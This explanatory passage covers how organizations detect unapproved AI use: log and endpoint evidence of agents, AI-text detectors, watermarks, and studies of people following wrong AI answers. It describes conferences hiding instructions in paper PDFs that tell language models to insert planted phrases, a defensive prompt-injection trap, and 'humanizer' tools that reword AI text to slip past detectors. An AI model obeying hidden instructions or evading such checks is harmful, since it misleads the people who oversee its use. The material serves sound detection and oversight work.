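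Security software finds AI services in web logs by comparing addresses with a catalog. Microsoft's catalog lists more than 31,000 applications, but *Detecting Shadow AI* quotes the company's warning that its product "can't discover apps that aren't in the catalog". AI features inside approved software are also hard to distinguish from its other features, because clicking "summarize" in a word processor may contact the same company's servers as saving a file.

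Expense claims miss anyone who uses a free account. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) draws on thousands of pages of chat logs that reporters obtained from cities in Washington state. One of them, Everett, had paid for ChatGPT subscriptions for four employees while other staff used the free version, so a search of the city's spending would have found only those four.

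Code can show how a model's output reaches a decision. Suppose a benefits office has a script that asks a model to rate the urgency of each letter from 1 to 5, then writes the rating in the column caseworkers use to sort their queue. The script shows that the model helps decide whose case comes first. To show that the model affected a particular applicant, an investigator would also need a dated rating for that person's letter.

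A chat history can show whether someone checked the output. An Everett employee asked ChatGPT for the main themes in public comments on the city's development plan, and it reported "significant concerns" about rapid growth. The employee replied that the 29 comments in question seemed to support more housing. A web log would record the same visit to ChatGPT whether the employee challenged the answer or pasted it into a report.

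But a chat history exists only if someone keeps it. Sanford found no chats from elected officials in the cities' records, although Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, said she had used both ChatGPT and Claude for work. She said her ChatGPT conversations had not been saved because she wasn't logged in. Seattle tries to prevent such gaps by requiring that every AI tool it approves can export all prompts and outputs, according to MRSC, which advises local governments in the state.

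### What AI agents leave on a computer

AI agents can be harder to find than chatbots because an agent may be a homemade script of a few dozen lines, with no product name or installer. *Detecting Shadow AI*, published in November 2026, describes six layers of evidence that agents can leave on a Windows computer:

- identity, such as a program's name, location and publisher
- current activity, such as the other programs it starts
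- network connections
- installation records
- configuration files and other stored settings
- history, meaning traces of programs that ran earlier

The study also sorts agents and related software into nine classes. They differ in which layers give the strongest evidence.

| Class | Example | Layers with the strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code | Identity, activity, network, configuration, history |
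| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop | Identity, network, installation, configuration, history |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor | Identity, network, installation, configuration, history |
| AI assistants added to code editors | GitHub Copilot | Network, installation, configuration |
| Software that runs models on the computer itself | Ollama | All six |
| Browsers and extensions with built-in agents | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history |
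| Toolkits for building agents | CrewAI | Network, installation |
| Homemade agents | A script that calls a model and runs commands | Activity, network |
| Supporting infrastructure | A server that gives agents access to tools | Activity, configuration |

On the researchers' test computer, Claude Code left evidence in all six layers. A short Python script written to behave like an agent left evidence in only two, through its connection to an AI service and the commands it ran. A list of installed software would have shown nothing unusual, because Python is a common program.

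### The behavioral twin

Security software often catches unknown programs by their behavior. The researchers argue that looking for programs that keep a connection to an outside service and run commands can't by itself identify AI agents, because an agent can have a "behavioral twin" that doesn't use AI. They ran a script that connected to Anthropic's AI service and passed commands to Windows, then ran the same script connected to a public directory of Python software instead. The two programs behaved identically, but only the first was using AI.

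We can describe any program $p$ by its behavior, $\beta(p)$, and by the identities of the software and the services it contacts, $\iota(p)$. Suppose a detection rule $f$ considers only behavior. For an agent $a$ and its twin $b$,

$$\beta(a) = \beta(b) \quad \Rightarrow \quad f(\beta(a)) = f(\beta(b))$$

The rule must therefore either flag both programs, which is a false alarm for the twin, or flag neither and miss the agent.

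The researchers concede that the argument is trivial, but it matters because ordinary software is often nearly a twin. For example, when a programmer installs a package, the installer downloads files over an encrypted connection and runs commands. Better behavioral rules could still be possible, since a model's answers arrive in a distinctive rhythm that most other services lack. The researchers did not test a rule based on that rhythm.

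The program Agent Detector first checks whether another program is communicating with a known AI service. If so, it checks whether that program also runs commands. Agent Detector doesn't block anything, but it shows the user a notice about the organization's AI policy.

### How well the detector worked

The researchers tested Agent Detector on one laptop with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 benign workloads, and repeated the test five times. The synthetic agents imitated the connections and commands of real agents but did no real work. The AI components were software that is not an agent by itself, such as a script that queries a model but can't act on the answer. The benign workloads included three exact twins and several ordinary programming tasks.

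For comparison, the researchers also tried a list of product names and two behavioral rules. The narrow rule flagged script-running programs, such as Python, if they had an encrypted connection and had started a command window. The broad rule flagged any program that met both conditions. The table counts a program as flagged if a method flagged it in most of the five runs.

| Method | Agents flagged (of 12) | AI components flagged (of 3) | Benign workloads flagged (of 9) |
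|---|---|---|---|
| Product names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behavioral rule | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Broad behavioral rule | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behavioral rules flagged all three twins and a package installation. On the laptop itself, the broad rule also flagged a code editor and the program that draws the Windows desktop.

Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its reliability. It detected two of the agents in only three of the five runs, and it missed one agent every time when the researchers repeated the test with administrator rights. The researchers had also corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results on the same test, so part of the score shows only that the corrections worked. Nine benign workloads are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if they had been a random sample of office software, zero false alarms in nine would be compatible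 with a true rate as high as 34%. The comparison still supports the argument about twins, because the behavioral rules failed in exactly the cases where the argument implies they would.

The detector would miss more in everyday use. It scans periodically, so it can miss brief or intermittent activity. It also needs a way to recognize the AI service, and it covers only the computer it runs on.

Even a correct finding may be weak evidence of what people do. With administrator rights, the detector found background services of two AI applications running on the laptop, but these services run whether or not anyone opens the applications. By design, the detector never reads prompts or documents and ignores web browsers, so the analyst in the invented city who used a chatbot in a browser would not appear in its results.

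### How many organizations look for shadow AI?

The latest edition of a yearly study sponsored by IBM (2026) covers 602 organizations that suffered data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), 32% of them had a finished policy for managing AI or detecting shadow AI, down from 37% in the previous edition. Another 33% were still developing one, and 35% had none.

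Only 29% reported regular audits for unapproved AI, down from 34%, but it is unclear which group the 29% is a share of. The earlier 34% was a share of only the organizations that already had an AI policy (IBM, 2025). If the same is true of the 29%, about 9% of all the organizations ran such audits (29% of the 32% with a policy).

Neither number directly measures how many organizations can detect shadow AI, because an organization may keep excellent web logs without an AI policy, or have a policy and never check its logs. The sample was not random, and the researchers who chose it thought it favored organizations with mature security programs. IBM is itself a security vendor. Each edition covers different organizations, so the drop from 37% to 32% doesn't mean that any organization abandoned its policy.

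The organizations are evidently discovering some shadow AI, since 43% reported a security incident involving it, up from 20%. But a security incident usually involves leaked data or disrupted systems, so a false sentence in a committee paper is unlikely to count as one.

### From a log entry to a decision

A logged visit to an AI website does not show whether the AI's output affected a decision, as a child protection case in the Australian state of Victoria illustrates. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by Victoria's information commissioner (OVIC), examines a worker's use of ChatGPT to draft a report for a children's court. Nearly 900 employees of the worker's department, almost 13% of its staff, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023, according to the findings reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

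Those visits could have been for anything from court reports to personal messages, so the department had to examine the documents themselves to find affected cases. It reviewed a year of cases from the worker's unit and found 100 with signs that ChatGPT might have helped to draft something. The signs were not proof, but they showed which children's files might be affected, which could not be learned from the number of website visits.

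An organization can better judge whether a decision relied on AI by comparing the times in a chat log with the times of edits to the decision file. The city in the invented example could have done this if it had given its analyst an approved chatbot that keeps its history and had stored the memo in a system that saves old versions.

| Time on Tuesday | Chat log | Memo's version history |
|---|---|---|
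| 2:02 pm | The analyst uploads the evaluation and asks for a one-page summary | Only headings |
| 2:03 pm | The answer includes "There is no evidence that the visits reduce emergency admissions" | No change |
| 2:09 pm | No activity | 380 words appear in a single edit, including that sentence |
| 4:40 pm | No activity | The manager cuts the memo to half a page and keeps the sentence |

The timing alone would be weak evidence, because people who use a chatbot all day will often have used it shortly before an unrelated edit. If someone makes $k$ requests at random times in a working day of $T$ minutes, the chance that at least one falls in the $w$ minutes before a given edit is roughly

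$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{w}{T}\right)^k$$

If requests are spread randomly over an eight-hour day, the chance that at least one falls in a given ten-minute window is about 4% for someone who makes two requests, 22% for someone who makes 12, and 57% for someone who makes 40. Timing is therefore most informative about people who seldom use AI.

Matching words are much stronger evidence. Two people are unlikely to write the same long sentence by chance, so finding it in the chat at 2:03 and in the memo at 2:09 would leave little doubt that the analyst copied it from the chat. The investigator should still check whether the sentence was already in the evaluation, an earlier draft or the analyst's own request, because chatbots often repeat text that users give them.

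The KNKX news report *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026) made this kind of comparison between a city employee's ChatGPT chats and the documents for a contract to replace the city's billing software. On March 13, 2025, the employee gave ChatGPT an old request for proposals and asked for a new one in the same style. The employee also asked for requirements that "would favor VertexOne over Origin Smart City", two of the competing suppliers, and later for one that would exclude Origin "without explicitly saying so". At least 16 of the 350 requirements in the final document matched ChatGPT's wording exactly.

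VertexOne won with 275 points to Origin's 190, although its bid cost about $1 million more. The matching text proves that AI output entered the decision file, but not that it changed the winner. Before the employee asked ChatGPT to write the requirements, staff had watched demonstrations by both companies, and the employee had written that VertexOne was "by far everyone's strong preference". The committee might have chosen VertexOne under neutral requirements too. The city hired an independent investigator, and the mayor said there was more context than the records showed.

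A chat log can also make AI look more influential than it was. An Everett employee asked ChatGPT to write a speech for the city's mayor, but Sanford reports that the speech the mayor gave, as shown in a video of the event, was only vaguely similar to ChatGPT's draft. By contrast, about half the sentences in a letter from Bellingham's mayor supporting a grant application fully or partly matched ChatGPT's draft. The two requests looked much alike, so only the final speech and letter could show how much of the output people had kept. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) made the same kind of comparison in Kingsland, tracing a dated request to a law the city council later passed.

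### Phones and documents from outside

An employee can photograph a page with a personal phone and ask a chatbot to summarize it over mobile data, leaving nothing in the organization's logs. If the employee then types the summary into a memo, the version history will show ordinary typing. An infrastructure manager interviewed by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues pointed out that many staff worked from home or out on site, where they might use AI on their own devices.

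Blocking AI websites can make the logs harder to interpret. Of the 27 organizations in those interviews, only one reported no shadow AI, which it attributed to blocking unapproved tools early and comprehensively. The block may well have worked, but the office logs would look the same if staff had switched to using AI on their phones. The organization would need other evidence, such as interviews about how people do their work, to tell the difference.

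An organization's device and network records don't show how an outside document was produced. When the consultancy sent its evaluation of the home visits, the city's email system would have recorded only that a PDF arrived. Any chat log would be on the consultancy's systems or in a consultant's private account, and the city could demand to see it only if the contract gave it that right.

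## Can AI text be recognized in the documents themselves?

The city could still look for signs of AI in the text of the consultancy's PDF. The strongest sign is a chatbot's remark to its user, such as "Sure, here is your paragraph", that the user pasted in with the rest of the text. The organizers of NeurIPS (2026), a large machine learning conference, call this "AI residue". People hardly ever write such remarks by accident, so finding one is close to proof that someone copied from a chatbot.

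Web links can contain a similar trace. ChatGPT adds a tag with its own name to many of the links it supplies, and the tag stays when someone copies the link into a memo. The tag proves only where the link came from, because the writer may have used ChatGPT to find a source, then read it and written the paragraph unaided. An organization can search thousands of files for these tags and for stock chatbot remarks, but a quick proofread removes both.

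### Checking every reference

A nonexistent reference is weaker evidence than a pasted remark, because people also garble citations. But an organization can check for such references systematically. ICLR, another machine learning conference, did this with the papers submitted for its 2026 meeting. Its software extracted each paper's references, looked them up in several bibliographic databases and on the web, and flagged those with no match or badly wrong details.

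Many of the flagged references were real. Some authors, for example, had translated a foreign title into English, so the databases had no entry under that name. ICLR therefore had the senior researchers who oversee groups of papers check the flags, and the heads of the program then checked them all again. At least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR rejected papers with references confirmed to be invented and let their authors appeal.

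An agency could check a decision file the same way, by listing every article, report and court case it cites and having someone investigate any that a search can't find. That person should also open the works that do exist, because a model can cite a real article for a claim that isn't in it.

This kind of search catches only careless use. A writer who checks the references will remove the false ones, and a chatbot with a search tool can supply real ones. In either case, the model may still have written all the surrounding text. The search also works only on documents that contain references. The health department's policy on teen pregnancy still had its citations, but the manager in the invented city had cut the only false one.

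### A trap in the papers

An organization can plant a trace of its own instead of looking for those that AI happens to leave. The best-documented case comes from peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers to help conferences decide which to accept.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) assigned each of its 2026 reviewers one of two rules. One banned language models entirely, while the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive rule had to work under the ban. Under ICML's *LLM Policy*, reviewers who broke their assigned rule could have their own papers rejected.

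*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organizers enforced the ban. They compiled 170,000 phrases, randomly picked two for each paper, and hid an instruction in the paper's PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. A person reading the PDF would not see the instruction, but a reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted the answer would probably submit a review containing both phrases.

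The chance of picking any particular pair was below one in ten billion, so a human reviewer was very unlikely to use the right pair by coincidence. The organizers estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at 0.0001. Someone also read every flagged review to check whether the reviewer had only been reporting the hidden text.

The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of those reviewers; the rejected papers were about 2% of all submissions. The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews written under the permissive rule, so the share among reviews written under the ban must have been higher.

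Even that share would be a minimum. In tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. Reviewers who reworded the answer could escape detection, and the trap was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues stress that a flag shows only that the reviewer used a model at some point, not that the review was bad.

NeurIPS tried hiding instructions in papers later in 2026, and many reviewers noticed. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer found one after converting a PDF to a Word document. He at first rejected the paper because he assumed its authors were trying to manipulate the reviews. The phrases meant to appear in AI-written reviews included "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer might easily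 write. If NeurIPS relied on a few phrases like this for every paper, a match would be much weaker evidence of AI use than a match with one of ICML's random pairs.

A grant agency could hide the same kind of instruction in applications it sends to outside assessors. It would have to do so before they read the applications, so the method can't detect AI use in a memo already on file. A hidden instruction also changes the AI's output, so it is a poor choice for an agency that lets its assessors use AI and relies on what they write.

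### Watermarks inside the model

A model's developer can build a watermark into everything the model writes. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo et al., 2024) summarizes one design. Before choosing each new word, the software uses the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, then makes green words slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, but someone who knows how to reconstruct the lists can check for the watermark by counting the green words.

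If half the vocabulary is green, a text of $T$ words without the watermark should contain about $T/2$ green words. The number of standard deviations by which an actual count $g$ exceeds this is

$$z = \frac{g - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

Suppose 70% of the words are green. A 200-word passage would then have 140 green words where we would expect 100, so $z$ is about 5.7, and the probability of getting that many by chance is less than one in ten million. The test would be useless for the sentence that misled the invented committee, because it has only ten words, and seven or more of ten words will be green about 17% of the time without any watermark.

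Watermarks also depend on the developer's cooperation. An agency can't test for one that the developer never added or won't help it detect.

### How detectors judge a single document

Text without a planted trace can only be recognized by its style. Fortune (2026) reports that Barron's found the pattern "it's not X, it's Y", a supposed hallmark of AI, in 208 corporate documents in one year. People used the pattern long before chatbots, so it is weak evidence that AI wrote any one of those documents. Detectors combine many such small clues.

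Some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word is. Models tend to produce likely words, so these detectors treat very predictable text as AI-written. Others are classifiers, which learn the difference from large collections of human and AI writing. GPTZero, a commercial detector, relies on predictability and on how much it varies within a text. Its competitor Pangram is a classifier that, by default, splits a document into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags each window whose estimated probability of containing AI text exceeds 75%. A document scores 100% if Pangram flags every window, even if a person wrote some of the words.

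Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages were by 99 established writers and dated from before 2022. Three leading models wrote the AI passages, either from a short request or by imitating five samples of an author's work.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, short request | AI passages missed, imitated style | AI passages missed, imitated scientific style |
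|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | Under 1% | 18% | 29% |

In a larger test, reported in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a newer version of Pangram also produced very few false positives, flagging two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. A freely available detector had flagged 1,593. But Pangram caught only 71% of AI text in languages other than English. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) reports that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text.

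A detector's false positive rate also depends on which verdicts are counted as AI. GPTZero and Pangram can label a document "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted both mixed and low-confidence verdicts as AI.

Window size also affected the results when NeurIPS checked 2026 submissions of position papers, which argue for a point of view and which authors had to write substantially themselves. Pangram scored 43% of the papers at 90% or higher with its usual windows, but only 13% with windows of about 100 words. The organizers chose the smaller windows to avoid accusing authors over a few AI sentences, although this also made Pangram miss more AI text. They rejected 178 papers outright and, for another 123, asked for evidence, such as a version history, that AI had not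 supplied the substance.

### Edited text and non-native writers

Most memos mix human and model writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on this kind of mixed text, using 642 abstracts of published papers. Neither detector flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013–2015. After a model rewrote the abstracts to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% of those from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%.

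The ideas in these abstracts were still the researchers' own. Karr and colleagues then ran the AI rewrites, including abstracts that the model had composed from scratch, through a "humanizer", a program that rewords AI text to evade detectors. More than 96% escaped both detectors. Detectors may therefore be more likely to flag a memo that someone openly polished with a chatbot than one that AI wrote and someone disguised.

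NeurIPS got a more reassuring result: Pangram flagged none of ten passages that a model had proofread or lightly copyedited. The sample is very small, but the instructions probably explain much of the difference, since Karr and colleagues told their model to rewrite the prose, not just correct it. NeurIPS also found that Pangram never flagged a passage in which AI had written the last 20% or less, so it would probably miss a chatbot's sentence in an otherwise human memo.

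AI detectors have mistaken the work of non-native writers for AI text. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 study of seven detectors, one of which labeled nearly 98% of English test essays by Chinese students as AI. One explanation is that people writing in a second language use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their text more predictable.

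More recent results vary widely by detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. One detector, Binoculars, wrongly flagged almost none, while another flagged all of them. Professional human editing lowered one detector's false positive rate from 17% to 8% and raised another's from 20% to 27%, so these detectors were reacting partly to polish. One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. The study did not include Pangram or GPTZero, so it doesn't show whether those two are fair to non-native staff.

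### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the documents it flags if few of the documents contain AI text. Suppose an agency checks 1,000 memos with a detector that catches 90% of AI-written memos and wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones.

| | If 10% of memos are AI-written | If 1% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written memos flagged | 90 of 100 | 9 of 10 |
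| Human memos flagged | 18 of 900 | About 20 of 990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | About 31% |

If $\pi$ is the share of memos that AI wrote, $s$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ its false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1 - \pi) f}$$

When AI text is rare, the share of flags that are right depends heavily on the false positive rate $f$. If only 1% of memos were AI-written and Pangram's rate of 2 in 20,100 held for them, about 99% of flags would be right. But the agency can't assume that a rate measured on web pages applies to its own memos. Epoch AI found no false positives in 495 passages, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of 0.6%. At that rate, only about 60% of flags would be right.

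The agency can measure $f$ by running the detector on memos its staff wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It can also limit the search to files that already look suspicious, such as those with a nonexistent reference, because $\pi$ is higher among them, which makes each flag more reliable.

### Estimating the share in a whole collection

An agency that wants to know how much of its writing comes from AI doesn't need to reach a verdict on any single memo. Suppose a certain adjective appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of AI sentences, and the agency finds it in 2% of its recent sentences. If $\alpha$ is the share of sentences that AI wrote, then

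$$0.01(1 - \alpha) + 0.11\alpha = 0.02$$

which gives $\alpha = 0.1$, or 10%. Nobody can tell which sentences these are, so the method accuses no one.

Liang and colleagues developed this idea into a method that uses many words at once. They collected peer reviews from before ChatGPT and had a language model write reviews of papers under the same instructions. They then counted how often each adjective appeared in human and in AI sentences. From these counts they calculated, for each new sentence $x_i$, how probable its particular set of adjectives would be if a person had written it, $P(x_i)$, and if AI had, $Q(x_i)$. The estimate is the $\alpha$ that makes the whole collection most probable, which means maximizing this product over all $n$ sentences:

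$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \left[\alpha \, Q(x_i) + (1 - \alpha) \, P(x_i)\right]$$

Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had written or substantially changed 10.6% of the sentences in ICLR's 2024 reviews, compared with 1.6% before ChatGPT. The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline. The word "meticulous" had become almost 35 times as common. On test collections with a known mixture of human and AI reviews, the estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points.

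The estimate depends on the sample of human writing used as a baseline. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, applied the method to journal abstracts from 2021, before researchers had ChatGPT. With one baseline for all countries and fields, it attributed 4.4% of the text to AI on average, and 17% in economics and management. Separate baselines left the average about the same but greatly reduced the differences between groups. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) found a similar problem with review papers, where the method reported an AI share of 13.1% for papers written before language models were in use. An agency should therefore build its baseline from its own old documents, with separate baselines for legal opinions, care plans and press releases.

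A detector can also provide an estimate for a whole collection if the agency corrects for its errors. If the detector flags a share $r$ of all memos, the estimated share that AI wrote is

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

With the detector from the earlier example, flags on 4% of memos would imply that AI wrote only about 2.3% of them.

Researchers have applied both approaches outside science. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the word-based method on business and United Nations texts. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) used Pangram on about 3,000 public documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources. Pangram helped fund the study.

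| Texts | Period | Estimated AI share | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate press releases on Newswire | September 2024 | 24% | Word frequencies |
| Complaints to a US consumer finance agency | August 2024 | 18% | Word frequencies |
| UN press releases | Third quarter of 2024 | 14% | Word frequencies |
| Chinese government-related documents | Early 2026 | 7% | Pangram |
| US government-related documents | Early 2026 | 5% | Pangram |

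The government figures are rough, with 95% ranges of 2–12% for China and 1–11% for the United States. The American sources also varied widely, from a 10% share in essays from an Army journal to no sign of AI in releases from the White House science office. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) found a similar rise in AI-written parliamentary motions in two languages, and found no motion that disclosed AI use.

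The available figure for the courts covers litigants' complaints rather than judges' rulings. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare* describes a study in which one in five complaints contained AI text.

### How many peer reviews does AI write?

The detector company Pangram estimated that more than 20% of the 76,139 reviews for ICLR's 2026 meeting were written entirely by AI. To check for false positives, it ran its detector on reviews from 2022 and found none flagged as fully AI-generated. ICLR's organizers ran two detectors on all the 2026 reviews but have not published a share to compare with Pangram's.

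A different detector gives a much lower number. *Sem-Detect* (2026) presents a method based on meaning and compares it with Pangram's on reviews of about 600 randomly chosen ICLR papers.

| Classification | Pangram's detector | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Human, refined by AI | 32% | 61% |
| Fully human | 44% | 34% |

Both methods detect AI in more than half of the reviews (56% and 66%). Their results differ mainly on whether AI wrote a review or reworded it, and nobody knows the true answer for these reviews. It is therefore safer to conclude that more than half of the reviews involved AI than that AI wrote a fifth of them, though even the safer conclusion depends on two imperfect detectors. *More Versus Better, Part III* estimates that over 30% of reviews at another venue, the journal Organization Science, had some AI involvement.

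When both detectors classified a review as entirely AI-generated, ICLR's organizers told the senior researcher in charge of the paper, who then considered the flag along with other signs of low quality. The organizers did not treat a flag as proof of misconduct, because they did not want to punish reviewers who had formed a reasonable judgment and used AI to write it up.

### Wording and judgment

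AI wording in a document does not prove that AI made the judgment. A reviewer can read a paper, note its faults and ask a chatbot to turn the notes into paragraphs. Liang and colleagues simulated this by reducing human reviews to outlines and having a model expand them. Their method counted the results as AI text, although the criticisms had come from people.

Across a large group of reviews, AI wording can still be a clue that judgments differ. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) looked at 8,015 ICLR papers that had both human and AI reviews. The average human score ranked a randomly chosen accepted paper above a rejected one about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. The AI scores may have matched the conference's standards less closely. But ICLR had also warned decision-makers about reviews that looked fully AI-generated, so they may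 have given those scores less weight. Separating these explanations requires testing how much the reviews influenced decisions, rather than detecting AI text more accurately.

A person can write a document themselves and still take the judgment in it from an AI. A reviewer can ask a chatbot whether to accept a paper, copy its score and then write the reasons in their own words. A caseworker can do the same with an urgency rating. In both cases, a text detector would correctly classify the text as human-written.

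*Who's Your Judge?* (2025) tried to recognize AI judgments from the scores alone. It reports F1, which combines the share of AI judgments found with the share of flagged judgments that did come from AI. On one dataset, F1 was 64% for single judgments and 85% for groups of 16 from the same source. An agency might therefore notice that a caseworker's ratings over several months resemble a model's, but it would find it much harder to show that AI supplied the rating in one applicant's file.

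## How can an organization tell whether an AI output changed a decision?

An AI output changes a decision only if someone acts on it, and people vary greatly in how readily they do. Researchers measure this readiness by deliberately giving people wrong AI answers. An organization can adapt these methods to its own files.

### How often do people follow wrong answers?

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

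About a third of the participants worked alone, and the others could consult a chatbot built into the survey. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the obvious wrong answer to the rest. Participants without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71% when its answer was correct and 32% when its answer was wrong. They were also more confident than the people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

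When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. However, the 80% overstates the damage, because people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong anyway. Wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles, but participants consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of those puzzles. If it had no effect when nobody consulted it, the loss when they did was about

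$$\frac{45.8 - 31.5}{0.528} \approx 27 \text{ percentage points}$$

Participants followed about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they received, but only about 27 of the 100 turned what would have been a correct answer into a wrong one. An organization that measures dependence by counting how often its staff follow AI output will overestimate it in the same way.

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents per correct answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. A caseworker who never learns how a decision turned out is more like the control group. A 30-second time limit made people worse at the puzzles but did not reliably change how often they followed wrong answers.

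Survey puzzles are very different from real cases, but doctors follow wrong AI answers too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. DecenTrialz's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists 44 participants, whose AI training had to include practice in evaluating a model's output. Each physician diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, physicians who received only error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on average, while those who received deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, they lowered them there by about 23 points. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial measures the harm done by wrong advice, not by AI advice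 in general.

A citation can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model's help, which raised their accuracy from 71% to 83%. They resisted the model's wrong answers 92% of the time when no cited source seemed to support them, but only 35% when one did. The physicians judged this support themselves, so some may have rated a source generously because the answer had already convinced them. Even so, the result suggests that a reference in a memo can mislead readers before anyone checks whether it exists.

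Explanations offer limited protection against biased AI recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the clinicians also saw visual explanations.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, describes an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers designed one task, a business problem, so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants with access to GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it than those without. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants with access worked faster and produced better work.

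### When people resist AI

People sometimes notice that an AI output is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, with help from an algorithm that scores each report from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault gave some reports the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the call workers' decisions.

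The call workers changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so the scores did influence them. But *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, which could show that a score made no sense. The committee in the invented city had no such evidence.

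People also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, so most of what it could have contributed never reached the answers of the physicians who used it. *AI Consilium* reports a 2026 trial in which physicians with AI did outperform those with conventional resources, but did not outperform the AI alone.

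How often people follow AI evidently depends on the task, what else they know and whether they get feedback. An organization therefore can't assume that a rate from a published experiment applies to its own staff.

### Deciding the same files again

The most direct test is to repeat past decisions without the AI output. The organization draws a random sample of decided files, randomly splits it in half, and removes the AI output from one half. Staff who have not seen the cases then decide all of them again.

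The unchanged files are needed because people are inconsistent. Two caseworkers can decide the same file differently, and so can one caseworker on two different days. If 12 of 100 decisions change when the output is missing, and 5 of 100 change when staff decide the same unchanged file again, then roughly 7 of every 100 decisions depended on the output.

Subtraction slightly underestimates the effect, because inconsistency can also cancel a change that the missing output would have caused. Let $q$ be the share of decisions that change without the output, $n$ the share that change on a plain repeat, and $d$ the share that depend on the output. If there are only two possible decisions and inconsistency affects all files equally, then

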